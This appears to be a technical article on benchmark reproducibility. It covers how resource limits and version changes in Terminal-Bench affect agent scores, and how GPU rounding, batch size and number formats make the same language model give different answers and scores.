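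Most of the improvement had little to do with memory or time. Repairing 28 tasks raised the agents' average total score by about 4 points, and five of those tasks accounted for more than 3 of those points. In all five, the old tests had rejected valid solutions. The pass rate on one, polyglot-c-py, rose from 5% to 80% after a change to the tests alone. In four other tasks, the repairs changed only resources or the container. Pass rates on those four rose by 2 to 12 points, which added about 0.2 points to the total score.

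This is consistent with the larger effects that Anthropic and Gupta and colleagues found, because both removed the limits altogether, while the repairs only ensured that the reference solution could finish. On the gpt2-codegolf task, for example, extra memory raised the pass rate from 15% to 18%, but Gupta and colleagues list the task among those that agents solved reliably without limits.

Repairing the environment can have a larger effect when it stops the agent program from crashing. Z.ai had earlier published a corrected version of Terminal-Bench 2.0 that adapted every container to Claude Code, for instance by installing a system tool that the program crashed without. Buchanan and colleagues cite Z.ai's finding that these changes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. Terminal-Bench 2.1 does not include them because changes made for one agent program may not help another.

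A broken environment can also make scores too high. In the overfull-hbox task, a faulty build left the tests without a correct answer to compare against, so wrong answers passed. Fixing the build lowered the pass rate from 53% to 37%.

### Terminal-Bench 4.0 and its version numbers

Terminal-Bench 4.0, from 2026, applies Anthropic's method to the whole benchmark. The maintainers first ran the tasks with far more resources than necessary, then chose settings low enough to be practical but high enough not to affect the results. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit. Terminal-Bench reports that the strongest models rarely or never reach it, and that most of the remaining errors occur when a model refuses a task or exceeds its output limit.

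Claude Sonnet 5 was an exception and sometimes ran out of time. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. A limit that rarely matters to most agents can still lower the score of an unusually slow or wordy one. Generous time limits also raise computing costs, since five attempts at each of the 66 tasks could occupy containers for up to 2,640 hours, though agents normally stop when they finish.

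The maintainers also removed eight tasks and fixed 19, so scores from versions 3.0 and 4.0 are not directly comparable. The new numbering system tells users what to do about such changes. A version number has three parts:

| Part that changes | What has changed | What to do with old results |
|---|---|---|
| First (3.0.0 to 4.0.0) | Tasks, instructions, tools or resources | Run the agents again |
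| Second (4.0.0 to 4.1.0) | The tests that grade the work | Grade the saved work again |
| Third (4.0.0 to 4.0.1) | Documentation and similar details | Keep them |

Regrading is possible because, since version 3.0, the tests have run in a separate container. According to Terminal-Bench, the runner saves the agent's files at the end of each attempt and copies them into that container. A corrected test can then grade old work without another expensive run. Snorkel AI, a company that contributes tasks, says the newer version 4.1 keeps the same 66 tasks but repairs their tests.

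The third category includes pinning a dependency that was previously free to change versions. This is harmless if the dependency has not yet changed in a way that affects the task. If it has, the old results came from a different environment, and keeping them would hide the drift. A version number records only the changes that the maintainers make or notice.

### Is a limit a flaw or part of the task?

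Some evaluators regard resource limits as part of the task. In September 2025, OpenBlock Labs submitted what would have been the top score on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench. It had given its agent 30 minutes for every task, although most tasks allowed only five, and the maintainers withdrew the score. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) compares the change to giving one student more time in an exam. OpenBlock's agent then came first again under the correct limits, so the extra time had not decided its rank. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* later listed the episode as an instance of cheating and noted the company's claim that it had not known the change was against the rules.

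This view makes practical sense because people who use agents have limited computer memory and patience, and an agent that fills a machine's memory may be a poor choice even if it would eventually succeed. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), in which agents try to speed up whole applications, has rules consistent with this view. It excludes attempts interrupted by an API failure but counts those in which the agent caused its own container to run out of memory.

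The opposing view is that a benchmark of problem-solving should measure whether the agent can solve the problem. Buchanan and colleagues call a fixed budget an arbitrary point, and their results with longer time limits show how much scores can depend on it. A limit is especially hard to defend if the task doesn't mention it, since the agent then has no reason to choose an approach that uses fewer resources. Terminal-Bench 3.0 partly addressed this objection by telling agents how long they have.

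The strength of each view depends on what uses up the resource. Memory use depends mainly on the agent's own commands, so an evaluator can reasonably treat a memory limit as part of the task if every runner enforces it the same way. Elapsed time also depends on the host, the network and the evaluator's other work, so a time limit can unfairly penalize an agent for delays it didn't cause.

Several benchmarks try to separate these causes. *ARE* (2025), which describes a simulated environment for agents, attributes speed to the model and server failures to the infrastructure. The environment has a mode in which every action takes one simulated second, so an evaluator can compare results with and without the effect of speed. In real-time tests, rate limits on commercial APIs lowered the agents' scores, and the researchers left those results out because they could not reproduce them.

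*AGIBenchmark* (2026) limits requests and output tokens, and sets only a loose time limit. It bases the time limit on the slowest model in the test, which produced 6.9 tokens per second. For example, that model would need about 48 minutes to write 20,000 tokens, so the limit would be at least 72 minutes, plus time for reading its input. Runs that reach the time limit are reported separately. Token limits can also put some models at a disadvantage. The developers had to raise the token limits after finding that they cut off successful work by models that reason at length.

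Scores also depend on how evaluators count failures. Gupta and colleagues counted every failure against the agent, including infrastructure errors. Buchanan and colleagues excluded infrastructure errors from their analysis of why agents fail, which removed about 27% of all attempts. If an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks and the infrastructure fails on ten others, its score is 50% if those ten count and 56% if they are excluded. Excluding them seems fairer, but it can inflate the score of an agent whose heavy memory use caused the errors.

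An evaluator can report scores at several limits instead of one. Buchanan and colleagues plotted the share of tasks solved against the time and tokens allowed. GLM 5.1 solved many tasks with a small budget, while GPT-5.4 also solved a large share but used more tokens. A buyer with a tight deadline and one who can leave an agent running overnight could use the same graph to choose different agents. Leaderboards usually give only one score, and Anthropic advises scepticism about any lead below 3 points on them unless the set-ups are known to match.

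## Why does the same language model give different answers on different hardware?

The machine that computes a language model's output can change the words the model writes, and therefore its score, even under greedy decoding with the same weights, prompt and software. Memory and time limits, by contrast, mostly affect the machine on which an agent works.

The cause is rounding, which can reverse the ranking of two almost equally probable tokens. How often this happens depends on the order in which each machine adds numbers and on how close the top tokens are in probability.

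### A matrix multiplication is a long sum

A language model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers. In each layer, it multiplies this list by large tables of learned weights, and every number in the result is a sum of products:

*y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ*

These sums are long. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model in which one such multiplication produces 4,096 results per token, each the sum of 14,336 products.

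A GPU spreads this work over its cores. The Nvidia GPUs in that study had 108 cores (A100), 114 (H100) and 142 (L40S). Normally, each core takes a block of results and computes those sums from start to finish. When there are fewer blocks than cores, some cores sit idle. In an example from Thinking Machines, a table of 1,024 × 1,024 results is divided into blocks of 128 × 128, which makes only 64 blocks. To use the idle cores, the GPU kernel can split each sum into pieces, assign each piece to a different core, and combine the results. This is faster, but it changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding.

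### What changes the order of the additions

The number of pieces often depends on the GPU. A common rule chooses the number of pieces to suit the number of cores. When Cooper and colleagues applied it to the same multiplication on different GPUs, it gave two pieces on the A100, eight on the L40S and 16 on the H100. They also ran six multiplications with one, two, four, eight and 16 pieces, and each multiplication gave five different results.

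Some software chooses a GPU kernel by timing several candidates on the machine and keeping the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues ran such a search on the three GPUs, it selected the same candidate on all three for only three of nine multiplications. Repeating the search on the A100 changed the winner for one of the nine, because two candidates were almost equally fast. Timing noise can therefore affect a model's output as well as its speed. But most of the settings in the search affected only speed, and the results differed between GPUs for only two of the nine multiplications.

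A large model may not fit on one GPU, and the number of GPUs it runs on can also affect its answers. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) examines tensor parallelism, a common method that divides each layer among several GPUs. In some parts of a layer, each GPU computes complete sums for its share of the results, so the number of GPUs makes no difference. In other parts, each GPU computes only a section of every sum, and the GPUs then add these partial sums together. For example, a sum of 14,336 products becomes two sums of 7,168 on two GPUs and four of 3,584 on four.

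Zhang and colleagues tested the model Qwen3-8B on AIME'24, a set of 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, using one, two, four and eight GPUs. The outputs differed between all four set-ups, and accuracy varied by more than 4%. Giving whole layers to different GPUs does not have this effect, because each sum is then computed on a single GPU.

Batch size is the number of requests a server processes together. A large batch provides enough blocks to keep all the cores busy, but with a small one it may be worth splitting the sums. A small batch may also call for different instructions, and the fastest GPU kernels for a single request often don't use the GPU's special matrix circuits. Cooper and colleagues compared the result of processing a request alone with its result in batches of up to 64. With Nvidia's standard library, the result changed at 11 of the 12 batch sizes for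 every multiplication and GPU they tested.

*Vosti* (2026), which describes a system for deterministic inference, lists several ways the inference engine also varies the computation. The engine selects which requests to combine, and it may process a long prompt in parts, reuse stored work from an earlier prompt, or check several guessed tokens at once. None of these should affect the answer, but each can change the sums.

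Thinking Machines gives an example from attention, the part of the model that combines information from earlier tokens. Suppose a GPU kernel handles 32 tokens at a time, and the engine has 80 stored tokens and 48 new ones to process. If the kernel processes the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the first and two for the second. If it processes all 128 tokens together, it needs four blocks, so the additions happen in a different order. Verma (2026) found in *Inference for Reasoning Models* that changing only the attention software within one inference engine altered the text on 39% to 55% of prompts.

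### Tensor cores add differences of their own

Nvidia GPUs do most of a language model's arithmetic in matrix circuits called tensor cores. Each tensor core instruction multiplies two small blocks of numbers and adds up the products. The tensor cores in two GPUs can give different totals even if both GPUs run the same kernel and split the sums in the same way.

*An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) points out that Nvidia's documentation describes the order of addition and the rounding as "unspecified", so researchers have had to work them out by experiment. In *Hawkeye* (2026), Badash, Boneh and colleagues used a tensor core to add the products 1 and −1, which cancel, and a third, very small product. If the small product appeared in the result, the circuit had kept enough digits to hold it. They could count the digits by making that product smaller until it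 vanished.

Such tests show that a tensor core lines up several products with the largest one, cuts off the digits that no longer fit instead of rounding to the nearest value, and adds what remains. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) found in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* that the number of products in each step and the number of binary places (the base-2 equivalent of decimal places) vary between generations. FP8 in the table is an 8-bit number format.

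| GPU | Products added at once, 16-bit formats | Binary places kept | Products added at once, FP8 | Binary places kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 4 | 23 | – | – |
| A100 | 8 | 24 | – | – |
| L40S | 8 | 24 | 16 | 13 |
| H100 | 16 | 25 | 32 | 13 |
| B200 | 16 | 25 | 32 | 25 |

A simplified decimal example shows why the number of products matters. Suppose two circuits each keep three digits and add 0.6, 0.6, 100 and 0.

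- The first circuit adds two numbers at a time. It gets 1.2 from the first pair, cuts this to 1 to line it up with 100, and ends with 101.
- The second circuit adds all four at once. It has to line up each 0.6 with 100, which cuts both to 0, so it ends with 100.

The exact answer is 101.2. Each circuit follows a fixed rule, so it would give the same answer every time. Real tensor cores are equally predictable. Badash and colleagues wrote a program that imitates them on an ordinary processor, and its results matched the GPU's exactly on 100,000 random multiplications.

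The A100 and L40S have identical tensor-core arithmetic in BF16, according to Khattak and Mikaitis, so different outputs on these two GPUs must come from something else, most likely the way the software splits the sums. In a test that supports this, Cooper and colleagues ran the same GPU kernel on an A100, an L40S and an H100, using tensor cores and the TF32 format. The A100 and L40S gave identical results on all nine multiplications, while the H100's results differed from both on all nine.

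### Random timing or changing load?

A popular explanation for varying answers is that a GPU's cores add their partial results in the order they finish, which is unpredictable. Yuan and colleagues, for instance, attribute the order of additions to the scheduling of parallel threads. This can happen. Cooper and colleagues tested a GPU kernel that combines partial results in order of arrival, and in 15 of 18 cases, all 50 runs gave different results.

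But Thinking Machines argues that this is not why language models give different answers on the same machine. The GPU kernels that normally run a model combine their pieces in a fixed order, because developers have found ways to do so with little loss of speed. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical results every time.

Thinking Machines instead attributes the differences to changes in the server's load. A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch, so the batch size depends on how many other people are using it. The same set of requests would always produce the same answers, but a user who sends one prompt twice can't control the other requests, so the answers seem to vary at random. This can happen on any type of processor, not only GPUs.

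To test the explanation, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times under greedy decoding, and let each answer run to 1,000 tokens. The first 102 tokens were always the same. The answers first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The 1,000 runs produced 80 different answers, the most common of which occurred 78 times.

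Thinking Machines then repeated the test with batch-invariant GPU kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence that batch size caused the variation, since random timing would still have produced different answers. The test covered only one prompt and one model, and it does not explain differences between types of GPU.

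Cooper and colleagues saw a similar effect on a wider range of questions. They repeated greedy runs on the same GPU with different random seeds, which should not change the answers because greedy decoding involves no random choice. Between 6% and 25% of the paired answers differed in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and none differed in the other two. The researchers attribute the differences to changes in which requests shared a batch.

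An evaluator who repeats a greedy test on a busy server will therefore see some of this variation. Running the questions in the same batches on the same machine may give identical answers every time, but the evaluator still can't tell from this what another machine would produce.

### How a rounding difference changes a word

A model gives every possible next token a score, and the inference engine converts the scores into probabilities. Researchers measure the gap between two scores in nats, units on a natural-logarithm scale. A token that leads another by *g* nats is *e*^*g* times as probable, where *e* is about 2.718. A lead of 1 nat makes it 2.7 times as probable, while a lead of 0.1 nats makes it only 1.1 times as probable, such as a 52.5% probability against 47.5%.

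Yuan and colleagues show two BF16 runs that had produced the same text up to a certain point. The two leading candidates for the next token were "know" and "have":

| | "know" | "have" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 49.75% | 43.91% | "know" |
| Second run | 46.64% | 46.65% | "have" |

"Know" led by about 0.125 nats in the first run but had no lead in the second. This is a large change for a rounding error, but BF16 is a coarse format. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring BF16 numbers are exactly 0.125 apart, so if the two scores lay in that range, rounding one of them to the next number would have been enough to erase the lead.

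Most tokens are much less sensitive. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured token probabilities over 50 runs, changing the other requests in the batch each time. They tested four models on four types of chip, including Huawei's Ascend 910. Probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly changed, while those between about 0.2 and 0.8 varied noticeably.

The scores varied by similar amounts everywhere, so the difference comes from converting them to probabilities. With two candidate tokens, raising one token's score by 0.1 nats increases its probability from 50% to 52.5%, but if its probability is already 99%, the increase is less than 0.1 percentage points. A model that is almost certain of the next token will therefore choose it on any machine.

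Fu and colleagues also found that the variation was similar in size for all four models and all four chips. It hardly changed between Gemma 3 models with 270 million and 12 billion parameters. They infer that some models' answers diverge more often because those models write longer answers or more often choose between tokens with nearly equal probabilities, not because their arithmetic is noisier.

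This may not hold for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. Zhang and colleagues point out that a tiny difference can make such a model select a different sub-network, which could change the scores by much more than ordinary rounding.

### How often do answers diverge between GPUs?

Cooper and colleagues compared three models on A100, L40S and H100 GPUs. They ran each model on one GPU at a time, with the same software and greedy decoding. GSM8K is a set of primary-school mathematics problems, and MATH500 is another set of mathematics problems. The table shows the share of problems for which the BF16 output differed between at least two of the GPUs.

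| Benchmark | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67% | 71% | 89% |
| MATH500 | 80% | 84% | 93% |
| AIME'24 | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 31% | 99% | 100% |

The figures range from 31% to 100%. They count any difference in the text, including harmless changes of wording, so they do not show how often the final answer changed. The first difference appeared early, after an average of 65 to 208 tokens, depending on the model and benchmark.

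Llama-3.2's standard prompt includes the current date, so when Cooper and colleagues' tests ran past midnight, the model received a different prompt. In one case, the date change made the model's outputs seem to diverge between GPUs on 37.6% of problems, when none would have diverged otherwise. The researchers fixed the date in the tests they report.

To explain the remaining differences, they compare two quantities at each token. The decision margin is the gap in nats between the best and second-best tokens. The hardware shift is how much this margin changes when a different GPU does the calculation. The chosen token changes if the hardware shift favors the second-best token and is larger than the margin.

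Across 2.6 million tokens, the median margin was between 4 and 19 nats depending on the model, far too large for rounding to matter. But about 1% of tokens had a margin below 0.1 nats, and about one in 10,000 had one below 0.001 nats. For small thresholds, the share of tokens with a margin below the threshold is roughly proportional to the threshold, at between 0.06 and 0.17 per nat.

This makes it possible to estimate how often answers diverge. In BF16, the median hardware shift was 0.063 nats. Taking a density of 0.1 per nat, the chance that a token's margin is smaller than this is 0.1 × 0.063 = 0.0063. Half of these shifts will favour the leading token and leave the choice unchanged, so the chance of a flip at each token is:

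*p = ½ × 0.1 × 0.063 ≈ 0.003*

An answer of *L* tokens stays the same only if no token flips, which has a probability of (1 − *p*)^*L*. The chance that the answer diverges is therefore:

*1 − (1 − p)^L*

With FP32 arithmetic, the median shift between the A100 and L40S was only about 0.00002 nats, which makes *p* about one in a million.

| Length of answer | Chance of diverging in BF16 | Chance of diverging in FP32 |
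|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 6% | 0.002% |
| 200 tokens | 47% | 0.02% |
| 2,000 tokens | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| 20,000 tokens | Almost 100% | 2% |

A small chance of a flip at each token thus becomes a near-certainty over a long answer. This probably explains the high results for DeepSeek's model, which writes out long chains of reasoning. Higher precision reduces flips only gradually. Making the hardware shift ten times smaller makes them about ten times rarer, so only exactly equal results would eliminate them.

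This calculation simplifies the paper's method by using one typical shift for every token. Cooper and colleagues average over the whole range of measured shifts, and large shifts cause a disproportionate share of flips. With *p* at 0.003, the first flip in a long answer would come after about 320 tokens on average. On AIME'24 they measured 153 to 208 tokens, which suggests that the true chance of a flip is somewhat higher.

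The full method predicted the measured divergence reasonably well, with a median ratio of predicted to measured divergence of 1.5 across the 18 cases that had any. Many of the BF16 figures were close to 100%, which made this an easier test than it sounds, because any high estimate would have come close to them. The FP32 cases are harder to predict, but each is based on at most three problems.

The tokens where the answers first split provide more direct evidence. Their median margin was 0.125 nats in BF16, compared with the usual 4 to 19 nats, and less than 0.0001 nats in FP32. As the explanation predicts, the answers split at near-ties, and these were closer when the arithmetic was more precise.

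### How much can this change a benchmark score?

Yuan and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two were reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, and two were ordinary chat models. They ran each model with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU (A100 and L40S), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32.

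They also compared three number formats. FP16 uses 16 bits, like BF16, but rounds eight times more finely in exchange for a smaller range of values. The table shows the standard deviation of the AIME'24 score across the 12 configurations, in percentage points.

| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
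| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The paper's abstract refers to "up to 9% variation in accuracy". The corresponding figure in the table, 9.15, is a standard deviation, so the gap between the best and worst scores must be much larger. On the A100 alone, the first model's BF16 scores ranged from 36.7% to 53.3%, or from 11 correct answers to 16. Scores on the six L40S configurations had a standard deviation of 11.81 points, so the best and worst must have been more than 21 points apart. In FP32, the model scored 43.3% in every A100 configuration.

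AIME'24 exaggerates the problem because it has only 30 questions, each worth 3.3 points, so a few changed answers make a large difference. If a model had an independent 45% chance of solving each question, its score would have a standard deviation of about 9 points from chance alone. On the 500 questions of MATH500, the same model's score had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points across the 12 configurations in BF16.

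The standard deviations in the table are also uncertain by roughly a fifth, because each comes from only 12 configurations. FP16 appears worse than BF16 for the second DeepSeek model, but the difference between 4.60 and 6.00 could easily be chance. The overall advantage of FP32 is much clearer.

The reasoning models' scores varied more than the chat models', as expected from their longer answers. Answer length also varied, and for the first DeepSeek model on AIME'24, the number of tokens per answer to a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 across the BF16 configurations. At 50 tokens per second, 9,200 extra tokens take about three minutes, so a rounding difference could push a model over a time limit.

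Even in FP32, the two reasoning models' outputs diverged on 24% and 30% of problems in LiveCodeBench-Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. Cooper and colleagues found far less divergence in FP32, at most 0.51% on any benchmark. Yuan and colleagues compared more configurations and allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens, which probably accounts for some of the gap. The reasoning models' scores still had a standard deviation of only about 0.5 points. The differences usually appeared thousands of tokens into the answer, and many presumably did not affect whether the program worked.

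It is less clear which part of the configuration matters most. Yuan and colleagues found that token probabilities varied slightly more on the A100 than on the L40S, and suggest differences in the floating-point hardware as one reason. The tensor cores seem unlikely to be the cause, because Khattak and Mikaitis found that they behave identically on the two GPUs in BF16. Using four GPUs instead of two generally increased the variation on the L40S, but had no consistent effect on the A100.

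The evidence on batch size also conflicts. Yuan and colleagues found that larger batches made probabilities more stable, while Fu and colleagues found the opposite. But Yuan and colleagues varied the type and number of GPUs at a fixed batch size, whereas Fu and colleagues varied the other requests in the batch on a single GPU. Neither result justifies a general rule that large or small batches are safer.

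## Do hardware differences shift average scores or only add noise?

If a model gives different answers on two GPUs but has the same average score on both, the hardware difference only adds noise. But if one GPU lowers the model's chance of answering correctly, scores are comparable only if evaluators use the same hardware or correct for the gap. Most of the evidence suggests that hardware only adds noise, though few experiments have been large enough to rule out a shift of a point or two in the average score.

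### Why a rounding difference acts like a new random draw

Suppose an inference engine samples a model's tokens at random, and the model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly. On a second GPU, a rounding difference changes one word early in the answer, and the rest of the answer diverges. Rounding has no obvious connection with correctness, so the new answer should also have about a 60% chance of being right. The chance that the first GPU produces a right answer and the second a wrong one is 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%. The chance of the reverse is also 24%, and the two chances are equal for any success rate.

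With 500 such questions, about 240 results would differ between the GPUs, but the changes in the two directions would mostly cancel. The gap between the two scores would have a standard deviation of √240 / 500, or about 3 points. With 30 questions, the standard deviation would be nearly 13 points. Real benchmarks also contain questions that a model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong, so the actual gaps should be smaller.

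Under sampling, an evaluator can repeat the test until most of the score gap between two GPUs averages out. Under greedy decoding, repeated runs may give identical scores, so averaging them changes nothing. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), for example, reports no variation between repeated runs of six inference engines on Nvidia's L40, although the scores differed from those on an H100. Such a gap is strictly a systematic shift, because repetition does not remove it. But it may apply only to those questions, and the lower-scoring GPU might do better on a different set.

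Rounding could still lower the average if it were coarse enough to spoil the model's reasoning, or if its errors leaned in one direction. The second is conceivable because tensor cores cut off digits instead of rounding to the nearest value. A real shift would leave several signs:

- The gap between the GPUs would remain as the number of sampled runs grew.
- Many more answers would change from right to wrong than from wrong to right.
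- The same GPU would tend to come out behind with other models and other questions.
- If rounding was the cause, the gap would almost disappear in FP32.

### The same models on five clusters

The best-known evidence that hardware matters comes from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), which tested the same small reasoning models on five computing clusters with different GPU types and memory configurations. On AIME'24, scores differed between clusters by up to 8 points for OpenRS-1.5B and 6 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B. Differences were similar on AMC'23, a set of 40 competition problems, and there was some variation on MATH500.

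Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that hardware can measurably change accuracy, even after averaging over several sampled runs, each with a different seed (the starting value of the random number generator). The OpenRS models are versions of a smaller DeepSeek model with extra training. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested one of them on standard hardware, it averaged 28.9%, against 28.7% for the original. An 8-point hardware effect would be far larger than that 0.2-point difference.

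Whether the cluster results support the conclusion depends on the number of seeds. The paper's standard for AIME'24 is ten per result. Its main results, which come from other tests with sampling settings tuned for each model, give standard deviations between seeds of 6.0 points for Open-RS1 and 6.3 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B. Taking 6 points, the standard error of a ten-seed average is:

*6 / √10 ≈ 1.9 points*

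Five such averages would differ even if all five clusters had the same expected score. The gap between the highest and lowest of five normally distributed averages is 2.33 standard errors on average (4.4 points here), and it stays below 3.86 standard errors (7.3 points) in 95% of cases.

The 6-point gap is therefore unremarkable. The 8-point gap is just over the limit and would occur by chance about once in 40 comparisons. But it is the largest gap that Hochlehnert and colleagues report. If they made four similar comparisons, the chance that at least one would reach 8 points is about 9%.

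The limit is uncertain because it depends on standard deviations that were each estimated from only ten seeds. These were 4.6, 6.0 and 7.7 points for the three versions of OpenRS-1.5B. The lowest would put the limit at 5.6 points, which would make the 8-point gap quite convincing, but the highest would put it at 9.4, and the gap would then be within the limit.

This does not show that the clusters were equivalent. With ten seeds on each of two clusters, a shift must be at least about 7.5 points for an evaluator to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so the experiment would probably have missed a real shift of 3 points.

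### Averaging over many sampled runs

Yuan and colleagues provide a better test of whether such gaps shrink with repetition. Besides their greedy runs, they sampled answers at temperature 0.7 in six configurations, using two or four A100s and a batch size of 8, 16 or 32. In each configuration, they averaged each model's AIME'24 score over 16 runs and over 64 runs. The table shows the standard deviation of these averages across the six configurations, in percentage points.

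| Model | BF16, 16 runs | BF16, 64 runs | FP32, 16 runs | FP32, 64 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.72 | 0.37 | 1.18 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 1.51 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.13 |

Four times as many runs should halve the noise and leave any systematic shift unchanged. In BF16, the spread fell for all four models, by factors of between 1.4 and 4.6. Each spread is estimated from only six configurations and is uncertain by about a third, so these factors are roughly what one would expect from noise.

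For the first model, all six BF16 averages over 64 runs were between 54.2% and 55.2%. If single runs have a standard deviation of about 6 points, as in the tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, averages of 64 runs should have one of about 0.8 points from sampling alone. The measured value was 0.37, so sampling alone could account for the differences between configurations. Under greedy decoding, the model's scores on the same six configurations had a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Changing the batch size or number of GPUs thus affected a greedy score about as much as changing the seed affects a sampled one.

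Yuan and colleagues put more weight on number formats, arguing that low precision adds variance of its own, so evaluators who use BF16 may need more runs. In their MATH500 results, the first model's spread fell from 0.32 points in BF16 to 0.10 in FP32, which fits this argument. But a smaller spread between configurations does not make the average more accurate. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 11.46% in all six FP32 configurations over 16 runs, and 11.25% in all six over 64 runs. The configurations apparently produced the same sampled answers, so they shared the same sampling error.

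These sampled runs all used A100s, so they can't show whether one type of GPU does better than another.

### Individual answers behind a stable average

Two other studies compared types of GPU on the same questions. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) ran a model with 1.7 billion parameters on an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000, using batch-invariant software on both. Between 58% and 67% of the outputs differed, depending on the test, but accuracy never differed by more than 1 point. Of 54 confidence intervals for the difference in accuracy, two excluded zero, which is about what chance would produce. But both GPUs have the same architecture, so a comparison of less similar chips might find larger differences.

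Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared A100s with H100s in *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism*. They mainly studied LLaDA and LLaDA-1.5, two diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill in many of them at each step, whereas ordinary language models write one token after another. They tested the models on three sets of multiple-choice questions (PIQA, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge) and two sets of programming problems (HumanEval and MBPP).

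The paper's averages and disagreement rates are enough to calculate how many results changed in each direction. The table lists the more common direction first, regardless of which GPU it favoured.

| Model | Benchmark | Changes in the more common direction | Changes in the other direction | Gap between scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | PIQA | 6 | 3 | 0.2 points |
| LLaDA | WinoGrande | 4 | 4 | 0 |
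| LLaDA | ARC-Challenge | 7 | 4 | 0.3 points |
| LLaDA | HumanEval | 5 | 0 | 3.0 points |
| LLaDA | MBPP | 12 | 11 | 0.2 points |
| LLaDA-1.5 | PIQA | 8 | 7 | 0.1 points |
| LLaDA-1.5 | WinoGrande | 17 | 15 | 0.2 points |
| LLaDA-1.5 | ARC-Challenge | 5 | 1 | 0.3 points |
| LLaDA-1.5 | HumanEval | 11 | 5 | 3.7 points |
| LLaDA-1.5 | MBPP | 20 | 4 | 3.2 points |

The multiple-choice sets have more than 1,000 questions each. Changing the GPU altered only 0.5% to 2.5% of the results, and most of these changes cancelled out, so the scores differed by less than 0.4 points. This cancellation helps when comparing models' scores, but Fang and colleagues stress the underlying instability, which matters to anyone who relies on individual answers.

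The programming results are less reassuring. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split as uneven as LLaDA-1.5's 20 to 4 on MBPP would occur about once in 650 comparisons. The chance of at least one result this unlikely among the table's ten comparisons is about 1.5%. This is the clearest sign of a real shift in any of these experiments, but the GPU may not be the cause. The saved records are missing some software settings for some runs, so something else may have differed between the two machines.

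Rerunning the same problems would probably not resolve this. Fang and colleagues ran LLaDA-1.5 on HumanEval ten times with identical settings and got exactly the same outputs, and changing the seed made no difference. If MBPP behaves the same way, the only way to check the 20–4 split is to test more problems.

On PIQA, changing only the seed altered about 12% of LLaDA-1.5's answers, while changing the GPU altered 0.8%, but neither change clearly moved the average score. The two tests did not use identical settings.

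Fang and colleagues also tested ordinary language models on both types of GPU. Scores for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B differed by at most 0.5 points between the GPUs on each of the three multiple-choice sets. On HumanEval, the gap was 3.7 points for both Qwen2.5-7B and CodeLlama-7B, which replaced Llama-2 on that test. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so 3.7 points is a difference of six problems.

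### How much do agents vary without a change of hardware?

In agentic benchmarks, any effect of the GPU can be hard to detect because scores also vary a lot for other reasons. Bjarnason and colleagues ran 12 combinations of model, agent program and temperature ten times each on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, using their own A100s for two of the models and the developer's API for the third. Scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points between repeat runs, even though the researchers did not deliberately change the hardware.

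The median standard deviation was 1.5 points. Even if GPUs had no effect on scores, the gap between single runs on two different GPUs would therefore have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so a 3-point gap would not be unusual.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not make the scores steadier. Qwen3-32B, for example, still scored anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2% with one of the agent programs. The setting only made two attempts diverge later. For the model DeepSWE-preview, the median first difference moved from the 5th token to the 56th.

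A small difference early in a model's output can change whether it solves a task. In two attempts at adding a feature to Django, a web framework, Qwen3-32B generated the same first 93 tokens. The first attempt then continued with a plan to "search" for a piece of code, and the second with a plan to "check" the source. The first went straight to a single file and put the new code in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

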